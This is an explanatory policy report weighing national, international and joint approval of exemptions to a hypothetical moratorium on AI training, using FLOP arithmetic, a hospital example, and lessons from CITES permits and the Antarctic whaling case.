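# Who should approve exemptions to an international moratorium on AI training

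## What an exemption is and who could approve it

An international moratorium on AI training is an agreement among states to forbid AI training above a stated limit until they lift the ban. No such agreement exists, though researchers have drafted texts for one and some politicians want something close to it. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wrote that Congress must pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A moratorium that states were willing to sign would probably allow exemptions, for example for a medical model or for research into making AI safer. The developer's own government, an international body, or a group of states acting together could decide each request.

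An exemption is permission for a particular training run, or a class of runs, that the moratorium would otherwise forbid. The approving authority is whoever has the legal power to grant or refuse it. Export controls already work this way. The United States restricts China's access to advanced computer chips but, as VOA notes, allows some sales under licence, such as Nvidia's H200 processors. A single government writes that ban, grants the exceptions and can change both when it likes, whereas many states would share a moratorium, and each would have a stake in the exemptions the others receive.

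### What the limit measures

A training run is the computation that sets or changes an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Developers pass large quantities of data through the model and adjust the parameters slightly after each batch. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and each multiplication or addition counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. A cap in FLOP limits the total number of operations in a run, regardless of its speed.

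For language models of the usual design, engineers estimate that total with a short formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A token is a piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word. The factor of six is there because each parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the software works out how to correct the model.

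Suppose a moratorium caps training at 10^24 FLOP, the figure in a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit. A consortium of hospitals in one state then applies for an exemption to train a medical model using 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take that much compute, since 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24. Without an exemption, the hospitals would have to cut the product of parameters and tokens to a third, for example by using only 3.3 trillion tokens.

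Drafters like a FLOP cap because officials can calculate the size of a run before it starts and check it afterwards from the hardware. An H200 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, and a well-run project might get 40 percent of that. At this rate the hospitals' model needs about 87,000 chip-days, or roughly six weeks on 2,000 chips. An inspector who knows how many chips a data centre holds and how long they ran can calculate the most computation that any training there could have used.

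The amount of computation used in training is a poor measure of danger. A narrow model that reads X-rays may take more FLOP than a general model that can help an attacker, and as algorithms improve, developers get more capability from the same amount of computation. The need for an exemption also depends on how computation is counted. Suppose the hospitals start from an existing model that took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP and add only 0.5 × 10^24 of medical training. They need an exemption only if the rules add the earlier computation to the new. Whoever interprets the counting rules therefore holds some of the approving authority's power, because they decide which projects have to apply.

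### Why drafters leave room for exceptions

The cap blocks harmless training runs along with dangerous ones, so exempting the harmless ones makes the ban easier to live with. It may also make the ban last longer, because a government that can't get permission to train a cancer model has a reason to leave the agreement or cheat. And if states intend to lift the moratorium one day, they need evidence that larger models can be made safe, which may require training a few of them under close supervision.

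However, a model trained for one stated purpose can be used for others. A model that learns virology thoroughly enough to help with diagnosis can also apply that knowledge elsewhere, and staff who train large medical models maintain the skills to train other large models. Each exemption also sets a precedent for the next applicant. Drafters can partly address these problems by exempting whole classes in advance, such as models that only classify medical images. Someone would still have to decide whether a given training run belongs to an exempt class, which is a narrower judgement, but applicants would have a strong incentive to describe their runs so that they qualify.

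### Four steps, three designs

An exemption goes through four steps: application, technical assessment, decision and later oversight. The developer first applies, describing the run's size, data, hardware, location, purpose and safeguards. A technical body then estimates what the finished model could do and how it might go wrong, and reports its finding. In this report, "technical body" means the experts who assess a request, whether or not they also decide it. The approving authority then approves the request, approves it with conditions, or refuses it. Later oversight means checking that the developer trains the model it described and keeps to any conditions, and stopping the run if it doesn't.

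The choice of who decides can matter little if the other steps are left unsettled. If only experts from the hospitals' home state have seen the data and the code, an international committee has to rely on a summary written by a government with an interest in the outcome. If the hospitals are in one country and the data centre is in another, and the rules let them apply in either, they will choose the more lenient. Oversight also affects the decision. An authority whose inspectors can halt a run halfway can approve a doubtful case and watch it, whereas an authority without inspectors has to settle every doubt beforehand and will sensibly refuse more often.

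| Design | Who says yes or no | What the others do | Where the hospitals' request goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| National approval | The regulator of each state | An international body oversees the regulators | To their own national regulator |
| International approval | An international body | National authorities pass on requests and enforce the answers | To the international body, directly or through their government |
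| Joint approval | Several states, by vote, by consensus or by the absence of a veto | A technical body may report to the states before they decide | To their government, which puts it to the other states |

These designs are less distinct than they look in a table. International oversight of national regulators can mean reading their annual reports, but it can also include an override, the power to replace a national decision with the international body's own. A body that used its override in every case would in effect be running international approval. Joint approval can also resemble international approval, because the states would probably meet inside some organisation. The difference is that under joint approval the people voting are delegates who follow their governments' instructions, while under international approval they are officials who owe their duty to the international body.

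### Four tests

Speed is the time from a complete application to a usable answer, including the assessment. The slow progress of cyber diplomacy is a warning. The Indian Express opinion column *AI global governance needs China to sign on* recalls that a UN group of governmental experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms for the conduct of states, after which its 2016–17 round ended in deadlock. AI capabilities, the column adds, shift every few months. The comparison is only partial, because those experts were writing rules from nothing, while an approving authority would apply existing ones. But it does suggest that rules left vague in the treaty will stay vague for a long time.

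Legitimacy is whether those who must live with a decision accept that the right people made it fairly. They include states with no large AI developer, many of which are wary. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation helped negotiate the UN's Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. She told Goldberg in an interview that developing countries had asked whether talk of AI safety was "a way to prevent access". Some suspected a repeat of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which lets five states keep the weapons it denies to the rest. An exemption system that mostly approved applicants from rich countries would confirm that suspicion, whoever ran it.

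Respect for sovereignty is the degree to which a state keeps control over what happens on its own territory. This includes control over the exemption decision and over disclosure, because foreign assessors would see code and data that a government may regard as a national asset. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes President Trump making this objection in September 2026: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." A leading state may therefore resist a foreign technical assessment even if it keeps the final decision.

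Resistance to domestic bias means that a regulator does not treat firms from its own country more leniently than the shared rule requires, whether out of national pride or because jobs and military strength are at stake. A regulator passes this test if it would reach the same decision on an identical application from a foreign firm. The test also applies to international and joint approval, because officials may favour firms from their home countries and governments that vote can trade favours.

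The tests conflict with one another. Adding participants may make a decision more acceptable abroad but will usually make it slower. The surest protection against domestic bias is to take the decision away from the state concerned, which directly reduces its sovereignty. The tests also have no common scale, so two people who agree on every fact can still prefer different designs.

### Two errors, weighed differently

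An approving authority can go wrong by approving a dangerous run or by refusing a harmless one. A simple model shows why the parties to a moratorium would disagree about how much of each to risk. Let p be the probability that the run is dangerous, D the damage if it is and the authority approves it, and B the benefit lost if it is harmless and the authority refuses. Approval is worthwhile, on average, when

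p × D < (1 − p) × B, which is the same as p < B / (B + D).

Suppose the hospitals' home state puts the benefit at 100 units and the damage at 9,900. It should approve at any probability below 1 percent. A distant state that would suffer the same damage, but whose patients would gain only a tenth as much, should approve only below about 0.1 percent. If the technical body then reports a risk of 0.5 percent, the home state votes yes and the distant state votes no, though neither has misread the science. These figures are invented, and nobody can yet estimate p for a real model with much confidence, but the two states would disagree even if the estimate were perfect. Where every state must consent, an exemption can pass only if the risk is below the lowest threshold any state holds.

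Governments already differ on both B and D. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that the technological lead of American laboratories is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). On that view, refusing a harmless American training run also sacrifices some security. The Indian Express reports that China presents AI abroad as a development right, which is a different reason to consider refusals more harmful. A small state with no developers and no expectation of cheap access has little to lose from refusals and may reasonably want very few approvals.

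A mistaken refusal is also easier to repair than a mistaken approval. The hospitals can apply again next year with better safeguards, though this won't make up for the harm to patients whom the model would have helped in the meantime. A mistaken approval may be impossible to repair once the model's parameters exist, because a thief or a careless partner can copy them in hours, and withdrawing the permission will not delete the copies. This difference is a reason for caution in general, but it does little to settle who should approve exemptions, since a national regulator could be cautious and an international one lax.

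### Where governments stood in December 2026

None of the three designs is part of a treaty yet. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Michael Kratsios, science and technology adviser to the US president, rejected any centralised international control of AI, according to The Indian Express. In November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. Twenty countries and the European Union, among them Germany, Canada, South Africa and Singapore, instead called for keeping AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body. The United States, China and India did not sign the call.

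The US and Chinese governments have been holding direct talks. In September, the White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents, and China's State Council confirmed both in nearly the same words (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The first session had already taken place that month as part of trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 listed Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng as the chairs and 27 November as the date of the next round (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

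Limits on training were not on the agenda that Bessent had described, whatever the officials agreed that day. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models and warn each other of serious incidents, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He made no commitment to restrict the technology's development, according to *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* in the Chinese-language newspaper 世界新聞網, although Trump had recently told CBS that he did not oppose guardrails as long as they did not put the United States behind China. In an exemption procedure, shared testing methods would help with technical assessment and an incident channel would help with later oversight, but neither would give anyone the power to decide whether to grant an exemption.

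Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks. According to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that their countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". They will probably meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

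## The case for national approval under international oversight

National authorities already approve exemptions to other international bans, issuing permits for trade in endangered species under the CITES treaty and for scientific whaling during the whaling moratorium. Supporters of the same design for AI argue first that a national regulator is better able to stop a training run. If an international official turned the hospitals down and they went ahead anyway, the official could write to them and to their government, but a national regulator backed by a licensing law could fine them or order the data centre to switch off its machines, and a court could enforce the order.

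### What a regulator at home can do

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief by the campaign group ControlAI, outlines such a law for the United States. Developers would need a licence for training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and data centres would need a separate licence once their capacity passed 10^17 FLOP per second. The hospitals' 2,000 H200 chips can perform up to about 2 × 10^18 FLOP per second, twenty times that limit. The regulator would therefore already license the data centre where the hospitals want to train, and the operator would have to track its hardware and identify its customers.

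National courts also protect the applicant. The US advocacy group ARI (2026) proposes letting the government issue emergency orders to developers, subject to prompt review by a judge. The hospitals could similarly challenge a refusal in court, under procedures their lawyers already know. An international body would have to set up its own appeals process or rely on national courts to hear appeals.

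A home regulator can also see more evidence. Assessors may need access to a model's parameters, and may need to retrain it, to find out what it can do. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals to leave such tests to public bodies whose staff hold security clearances. They add that an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, may only be able to run the most intrusive tests on models from its own country.

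The test results may be secret too. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, contrasts them with the findings of FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers. No FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset, but a report on how well a model breaks into computer networks could easily be one. Supporters of national approval conclude that the people who have seen the evidence should make the decision.

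They also expect a national regulator to answer within weeks. No regulator has yet handled such a request, but the expectation is reasonable because the staff work full time, know the developer and don't have to wait for delegates to receive instructions from their capitals. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year, after much planning. A regulator could do much of its assessment while the company plans. But he assumes a threshold of about 10^26 FLOP. A cap of 10^24 would cover many more projects and lengthen the queue.

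National approval could also start sooner. The essay Keep the Future Human outlines a plan in which the US executive would first ask companies to stop new training runs above 10^27 FLOP and urge other countries to do the same. Domestic licensing would follow within about a year. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, took thirteen years from its founding to agree on its model text for inspections, according to Belfield.

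The last argument, plausible but untested, is that states will more readily sign a treaty that lets them approve exemptions themselves. It fits the position of the United States, whose officials reject centralised international control of AI, because only national approval would let Washington grant an exemption on its own. But the treaty would still require international oversight, which governments have also resisted. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections delayed arms control agreements during the Cold War. In the 1990s the US drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. A state might accept the power to approve its own developers but refuse the inspections that would make its approvals credible to other states.

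### Who signs the approval

Several proposals give the first decision to a national authority. They differ in what international overseers can do after a state makes a bad decision.

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan that Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge and two colleagues wrote for ControlAI, comes closest to a moratorium. In its first phase, countries would pass laws and set up institutions to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI vastly more powerful than people, for 20 years. The laws would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or that can escape the environment in which their developers run them, and require licences for models above a certain size. The second phase would add international institutions to keep the controls from collapsing because of rivalry between states or secret development. In the third, scientists would work out how to build very capable AI that stays under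 human control.

The national regulator grants the licence, which is the part of the proposal that resembles an exemption. ControlAI wants governments to turn their AI safety institutes into independent regulators that license developers before, during and after development. In the US version, the applicant submits a plan for managing risks, including a procedure for shutting the system down. A board of experts sets the thresholds and can order a shutdown later. The executive summary of *A Narrow Path* gives international institutions the task of keeping the system stable but no stated power to cancel a licence. A foreign government that objected to the hospitals' licence would have to persuade the regulator that granted it.

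Belfield proposes a licensing system rather than a moratorium, but his approval step would work under either. The first of the four institutions he describes is domestic regulation that tightens by stages. Companies would at first notify the government of a large training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need the regulator's approval before they start, as they do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. The second is an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, which would set common standards, monitor companies and data centres, and help spread the benefits of AI, but would not approve training runs itself.

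The third institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, would enforce the agency's findings. Participating states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that did not comply with the agency's standards. Because chips go out of date within a few years, a country could not protect itself for long by stockpiling. If it complied again, the others could resume sales.

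Cutting off a country's chips is a strong threat but a poor way to correct a single decision, because it punishes the state that approved the hospitals' run and leaves the approval in force. Exporters would be unlikely to go that far over one doubtful medical model. The threat is also much weaker against the states that control the supply, which Belfield lists as the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He thinks the agency would more likely begin as a group of US allies, without China, so it would not cover the country whose approvals Washington worries about most.

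His fourth institution is a public-private partnership, led by the United States, in which allied governments and companies would carry out the largest training runs together. Belfield argues that this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving them to large companies or single states. But it would complicate national approval, because the American regulator would be judging a project in which its own government was a partner, and a refusal would embarrass that government.

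Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, under which development above a compute threshold may continue only while it passes inspection. AI safety institutes would set the threshold and test models at intervals during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that the developer paused. The developer would therefore have permission until an institute objected, rather than a single approval granted at the start.

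The paper is less clear about who holds the final power. Its abstract gives the international network of institutes the authority to pause development, but its detailed recommendations leave enforcement, including pauses, to the states. If the network could halt the hospitals' run directly, the treaty would be close to international approval. If that decision belonged to the home state and it did nothing, nobody else named in the recommendations could stop the run. The recommendations do suggest that an international institution might carry out the inspections, to reduce suspicion between states. The treaty also has no special exemption for an international research institute, whereas several other proposals would allow the largest runs in a single shared laboratory.

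"Jurisdictional certification", which Robert Trager and co-authors proposed in 2023, moves the international body one step further from the developer. As Scholefield and colleagues summarise it, firms would need a licence to train above a compute threshold, and companies that rent out computing power could turn away firms without one. An International AI Organisation would certify states whose rules and enforcement met a common standard, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Belfield traces the idea to the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. His own proposed agency would monitor individual projects, but he sees the difference as one of degree.

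The hospitals' own state would license them. The organisation would assess whether the state's regulator had adequate laws, staff and procedures, without needing to review the hospitals' application. Certification therefore exposes fewer secrets than the other plans and is cheaper to run. But a regulator with excellent procedures can still approve a favoured domestic applicant without proper scrutiny, and the organisation would notice only if it reviewed individual cases after all.

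Plan A, a more recent proposal for a deal between the United States and China, relies on the two rivals watching each other instead of creating a single global regulator. According to Rodriguez and Cox, each country would regulate its own companies, and auditors would check the sites that hold the chips. International oversight would come mostly from the other superpower, which would rely on learning of a breach early enough to respond.

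### The hospitals apply at home

Whether the hospitals need permission depends on the plan's compute threshold. Their run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed the 10^24 that Trager and his co-authors suggested, but not the 10^25 in ControlAI's US brief or the 10^26 that Belfield treats as the emerging standard. This example again assumes that the moratorium sets the cap at 10^24 and that the hospitals' home regulator can grant exemptions. The six weeks of training are calculated from the size of the run and the number of chips, and the other durations below are assumptions.

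| Step | Who acts | Assumed duration | Day it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the application is complete | National regulator | 1 week | 7 |
| Assess data, code, purpose and safeguards | National safety institute | 4 weeks | 35 |
| Decide, and set conditions | National regulator | 1 week | 42 |
| Train the model, with inspections on the way | Hospitals and the regulator's inspectors | 6 weeks | 84 |
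| Review the regulator's decisions of the past year | International body | On average 6 months after the decision | About 224 |

The conditions attached to an approval would matter as much as the approval itself. The regulator could require the hospitals to train only on the data they listed, keep the parameters on secured servers and stop halfway for another round of tests. ControlAI's application licence would help after training, because it would require anyone who builds a product on the model to declare its purpose and sector. If the hospitals built a diagnostic tool and a drug company later wanted to design molecules with the same model, the company would need its own licence. A second diagnostic tool much like the first would get automatic approval.

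On these assumptions the hospitals have their answer in only six weeks. But the international body reads the file about 20 weeks after training ends (last row of the table), when the model already exists and someone may have copied it. The treaty could instead make the hospitals wait four weeks between approval and training so that the body could raise objections, which would move their finish from day 84 to day 112. But unless the body could also override the regulator, the regulator could let the run go ahead despite an objection.

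The quality of the first decision therefore matters enormously under national approval, and so does the honesty of the regulator who makes it.

### The assumption of independence

ControlAI proposes making the regulators independent so that ministers and companies can't pressure them. This fits China badly, because agencies in a one-party state work under the party's direction. A regulator that obstructed a national priority could expect pressure from the central government, local officials and industry. The two leading Chinese bodies for AI, the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Science and Technology, tend to enforce rules in campaigns, when the leadership calls for them. China might sign the treaty in good faith and its regulator might begin strictly, but then overlook underreported training runs and lenient safety tests until the exemptions no longer meant much.

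Provincial officials are a further weakness, because they gain from growth and prestige and so have reason to protect an AI company that brings both. During the national air pollution plan of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, disabled monitors and delayed enforcement to shield local industry. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities.

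One remedy is to require things that outsiders can check, rather than independence. China's civil nuclear industry offers a model. Its two nuclear authorities sit inside party-led ministries, so they are not independent in the Western sense, but they have competent staff and work alongside IAEA inspectors. An AI treaty could likewise require each regulator to show that it can assess a large model, and could let inspectors verify chips and training runs. International experts could also supply equipment and training to local authorities, which would be a tactful way to give observers access to the sites. The air pollution case suggests that the treaty should also make the central government responsible, although this concentrates power and would not help if the central government itself decided to cheat.

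International inspection works better for some parts of oversight than for others. IAEA inspectors account for nuclear material, which they can measure. Inspectors of a training run could similarly confirm how many chips the hospitals used and for how long. They could not measure whether the regulator was right to accept a risk, because that is a judgement, and a competent regulator under political pressure can write a convincing justification for a bad decision.

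Even the measurable part has gaps. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 percent of China's chips at sites open to its auditors. If China had the equivalent of a million H200s, the remaining 1.5 percent would equal 15,000 of them. Connected together, they could complete a run the size of the hospitals' in about six days, though a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than six months. Verification this good would make very large secret runs slow and risky, but it could not enforce a cap as low as 10^24 FLOP.

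### The same objection in Washington

The United States has stronger protections than China. Companies can sue an agency, courts can overrule it, and Congress can question its leaders. ControlAI's proposed US regulator would have a panel of commissioners with staggered terms, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. No party could hold more than half the seats plus one.

Still, that rule would let the president's party hold three of the five seats, and the president would choose the chair. ControlAI also accepts that Congress might prefer to leave the regulator inside a government department, and it places the British version, an "independent" regulator, under the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology. These arrangements protect a regulator from crude interference in a particular case, but they protect it less from a view that the whole government shares. If the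 administration believes, as Bessent has argued, that American laboratories' lead keeps the country safe, commissioners who share that belief will approve more American runs even if no one pressures them.

Companies could also influence a regulator through its funding. ControlAI would fund the regulator through fees from the companies it oversees, on the model of the US Food and Drug Administration. CFR, writing about industry-funded regulators in general, warns that the closest parallel to companies paying for their own evaluation is credit rating, where bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them. That model damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The danger grows when few companies pay. If five developers shared the cost equally, each would provide a fifth of the regulator's budget. ARI addresses a related problem, companies shopping for a lenient verifier, by having the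 government assign the private verifiers in its scheme.

So the objection applies to the United States too, with less force. This is a reason to base the treaty on verification and proven competence for every party, instead of treating China as a special case. Such a treaty would also be easier to negotiate, since Beijing is unlikely to sign a clause that singles out its officials as untrustworthy. But Washington would have to admit the same inspectors to American data centres, and Trump's remark that a leading country doesn't "open it up" suggests it would be reluctant to do so.

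## How national permits work under CITES and the whaling moratorium

Two wildlife treaties have long let governments grant permits to their own traders and whalers. CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, has been in force since 1975. It has 185 countries and the European Union as members and covers more than 40,900 species, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species* (2026). Members of the 1946 whaling convention have barred commercial whaling since 1986, but each government may still permit whaling for research.

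The whaling rules are closer to an AI moratorium than CITES is, because they combine a general ban with a national exemption. CITES mostly regulates trade that its members want to continue, but it has more checks on the governments that issue permits.

### Two offices and a finding

Every CITES member must name two national authorities. The Management Authority issues permits on the advice of the Scientific Authority, and both work with customs and the police, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 November* (2025) explains. Each member sends its trade records to the CITES Secretariat every year.

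Most of the species are in Appendix II, which covers species that uncontrolled trade could endanger. The Management Authority may permit an export only after the Scientific Authority advises that it will not be detrimental to the survival of the species. This advice is called a non-detriment finding. Under CITES's *Review of Significant Trade in specimens of Appendix-II species*, the Scientific Authority must also monitor exports after a permit is granted and recommend limits that keep the species numerous enough to play its part in the ecosystem.

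An AI treaty with the same rule would bar the hospitals' regulator from approving their training run until the national safety institute had found it safe. The regulator could still refuse after a favourable finding.

Appendix I lists species threatened with extinction. CITES allows trade in them only if the import is for non-commercial purposes, and the trader needs both an import and an export permit, according to Stellenbosch University's guide to the findings. The exporting state may not issue its permit until the importing state has made its own finding about the purpose of the import. An importing government that distrusts the exporter's science can therefore block the shipment by withholding its permit. For Appendix II species, the importing state only has to check that an export permit exists. The treaty lets members adopt stricter rules, however, and the European Union requires import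 permits for many of these species too.

### How often the finding is weak

Nobody knows how many exports go ahead on a poor finding or on none. Morton et al., who study the wildlife trade, point out that there is no central repository of findings and no peer-reviewed assessment of them outside the national authorities that wrote them. According to a 2020 CITES Secretariat report cited by the South African newspaper Daily Maverick (2024), 64 percent of the findings surveyed gave inadequate consideration to the precautionary principle, and 83 percent did not fully consider patterns of harvest and mortality. These second-hand figures cover only the surveyed findings, but they suggest that national authorities often skip the difficult part of the assessment. CITES can eventually recommend suspending the trade of a state that ignores the requirement, so the newspaper goes too far when it says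 that states face no penalty and calls the requirement "essentially non-binding".

The problem is worse for some species than for others. TRAFFIC's *What are NDFs?* reports that governments at a November 2023 CITES meeting discussed failures to make proper non-detriment findings for sharks, especially in Ecuador and Peru. For reptiles, *International wildlife trade quotas are characterized by high compliance and coverage* found that exporters mostly kept within their quotas, but that many governments did not adjust the quotas as conditions changed. Some quotas were also too vague to check, such as Indonesian ones that covered both skins and skin products. A developer could similarly keep to the FLOP limit in its exemption long after new algorithms had made the original risk assessment obsolete.

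### From selection to suspension

CITES has a procedure for correcting weak findings, the Review of Significant Trade. It works in five steps:

1. The Animals Committee or the Plants Committee, the convention's two scientific committees, searches the trade records for combinations of species and exporting country that look risky.
2. The Secretariat asks the exporting state how it reached its non-detriment findings.
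3. The committee drops the cases where the answer is satisfactory. For the others it recommends measures with deadlines, for example a survey of the wild population or a lower export quota.
4. The Secretariat checks, with the committee's chair, whether the state has carried them out.
5. If it hasn't, the Standing Committee, whose members are governments, may recommend that all parties suspend trade in that species with that state.

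The suspension is only a recommendation, and importing states carry it out by refusing shipments at their borders. It ends when the Standing Committee is satisfied that the exporter has fixed the problem.

Seahorses were the first fully marine fishes to go through the review. CITES members voted in 2002 to put the whole genus in Appendix II but delayed the listing until May 2004 (Foster and Vincent 2016, *Assisting Parties to meet their commitments*). *Seahorses (Hippocampus spp.) and the CITES Review of Significant Trade* (Foster 2016) traces the progress of the eight seahorse species the review covered. In 2013, almost nine years after the listing took effect, the Standing Committee recommended suspending Vietnam's trade in one of them, the spotted seahorse. Thailand, the largest exporter, stopped its own exports in 2016. By 2018 the review had ended legal exports from the combinations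 of country and species that had supplied 98 percent of recorded wild seahorse exports.

The effect on trade was smaller. Most buyers want dried seahorses for traditional medicine, and that trade largely moved to a black market, with exports continuing from countries that had banned them. The live trade, which supplies aquariums, changed more. *CITES makes a measurable difference to the trade in live marine fishes* reports that recorded exports fell after the listing and again after the review, while traders shifted from wild to captive-bred animals. Live fish are harder to hide than dried ones, which may explain part of the difference. The study could not establish how these changes in the live trade affected seahorses in the wild.

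*Holding governments accountable for their commitments* (Foster and Vincent, 2021) concludes that the CITES review of the seahorse trade did not clearly achieve its purpose of making trade sustainable. Some major exporters avoided the review by declaring export suspensions that were unreliable. The recommendations lacked measures of success and relied on precedents from other kinds of animals, and CITES did not have to consult seahorse experts when it judged progress. CITES had already revised the procedure by then, but Foster and Vincent wanted further changes.

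### Recent decisions

The review can also end without a suspension. ABC Color's *CITES revisará el comercio de varias especies amenazadas, incluidos tiburones y anguilas* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Animals Committee advised the Standing Committee not to recommend suspending Ghana's trade in chameleons and emperor scorpions, after Ghana had submitted scientific assessments. Facing a possible suspension, Ghana produced the evidence that should support its permits. CITES may also start to examine more than one species at a time. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that CITES members adopted a document on country-wide reviews in December 2025.

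The Standing Committee is less strict when powerful members want the trade. CITES has a separate procedure for reviewing animals that exporters declare as captive-bred, including Cambodia's long-tailed macaques, which laboratories use in medical research. In February 2025 the Secretariat recommended suspending trade in these macaques, and Japan asked for a delay. According to a press release from NABR (2025), an American lobby group for animal research, the United States, Canada and Kuwait supported Japan, and no country spoke for the suspension. In November 2025 the Secretariat gave Cambodia a list of reforms instead. On 5 October 2026 the Secretariat reported that it "cannot confirm or rule out the occurrence of fraud or corruption" in the trade (Flynn, 2026, *Cambodia was told to clean up its monkey trade*). The case was due to return to the Standing Committee in November 2026, about 21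 months after the Secretariat first recommended suspension.

India avoided a suspension. Several governments had raised concerns about the number and origin of animals arriving at Vantara, a private animal centre there, and the Secretariat recommended temporarily halting the trade. It withdrew the recommendation on 23 November 2025 because most governments on the Standing Committee hesitated to support it, according to Mongabay India's *CITES withdraws recommendation to suspend trade of endangered species to India* (2025). Daniela Freyer of the conservation group ProWildlife, who attended the meeting, blamed "political bargaining".

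CITES imposed sanctions on Laos in 2023 because the country had failed to act against wildlife traffickers. The Standing Committee lifted them on 4 November 2026, according to UA.News' *CITES lifts trade sanctions against Laos*. By then officials had inspected 25 shops and ordered six to close. Before Laos can export captive-bred macaques again, it must also set annual quotas for three breeding facilities, make each animal traceable and inspect shipments before they leave. Some conservationists thought the decision premature because Laos had not yet prosecuted the people who run the trade. Still, the sanctions gave the other CITES members a way to demand specific changes.

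### Whaling for research

The whaling convention gives other states much less control. Under Article VIII, any member government may grant its own nationals a special permit to kill whales for scientific research, whatever the rest of the convention forbids. The government sets the number of whales and the other conditions. Before issuing the permit, it must show the proposal to the Scientific Committee of the International Whaling Commission, the members' joint body. The committee can criticise the research plan, ask for changes or say that the killing is unnecessary, but it cannot block the permit.

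Japan started its first Antarctic research programme in 1987, as its commercial whaling there ended. The government granted the permits to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a Japanese body it subsidised. Article VIII requires whalers to process the carcasses as far as practicable, so the institute could lawfully sell the meat to help pay for its expeditions. Both the institute and the government therefore had reasons other than scientific results to continue the programme.

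| Antarctic programme | Seasons | Planned catch of minke whales per season | Minke whales killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JARPA | 1987/88 to 2004/05 | About 300, later 400 | More than 6,700 |
| JARPA II | 2005/06 to 2013/14 | About 850 | About 3,600 by 2013 |
| NEWREP-A | 2015/16 to 2018/19 | 333 | About 1,330 |

Each JARPA II plan also allowed for 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. By 2013 the whalers had taken 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. The minke catch fell from 853 in the first season to 103 in 2012/13, partly because activists' boats obstructed the fleet.

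### The court's test

On 31 May 2010 Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states. Australia did not need to show that Japan's hunt had injured it, because it claimed that each member of the convention has an interest in every other member keeping the rules. The two governments disagreed most about whether scientists needed to kill whales at all. Australia pointed to satellite tags, skin samples, photographs and underwater recordings, which could supply much of the same information, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The laws of whaling*.

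Article VIII leaves the permit to the government, so the International Court of Justice could have deferred to Japan's judgement. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), it instead applied an objective test, asking whether "the programme's design and implementation are reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives". The court checked whether the amount of killing made sense for the research Japan had described, and did not try to settle questions of science or whaling policy.

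On 31 March 2014 the court ruled against Japan by twelve votes to four. It accepted that JARPA II involved activities that could broadly count as scientific research, according to the press release in ELAW's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)*, but found that the evidence did not justify the programme's design. Japan had not seriously studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing. It had also kept the same objectives and catch targets when the actual catch fell far below them, which suggested that the research had never needed so many animals. The programme had also produced few scientific results. Vice reported that the court noted Japan had killed some 3,600 minke whales under JARPA II but could point to only two peer-reviewed papers based on them.

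*The ICJ Whaling Case* (Gogarty and Lawrence, 2017) identifies a weakness in the judgment. The court avoided defining scientific research and instead used a test from trade law to assess the programme against the programme's own objectives. A government that wants to kill more whales can therefore write broader objectives. Still, judges who are not biologists could apply this narrow approach, and Japan could not dismiss the result as a quarrel between scientists.

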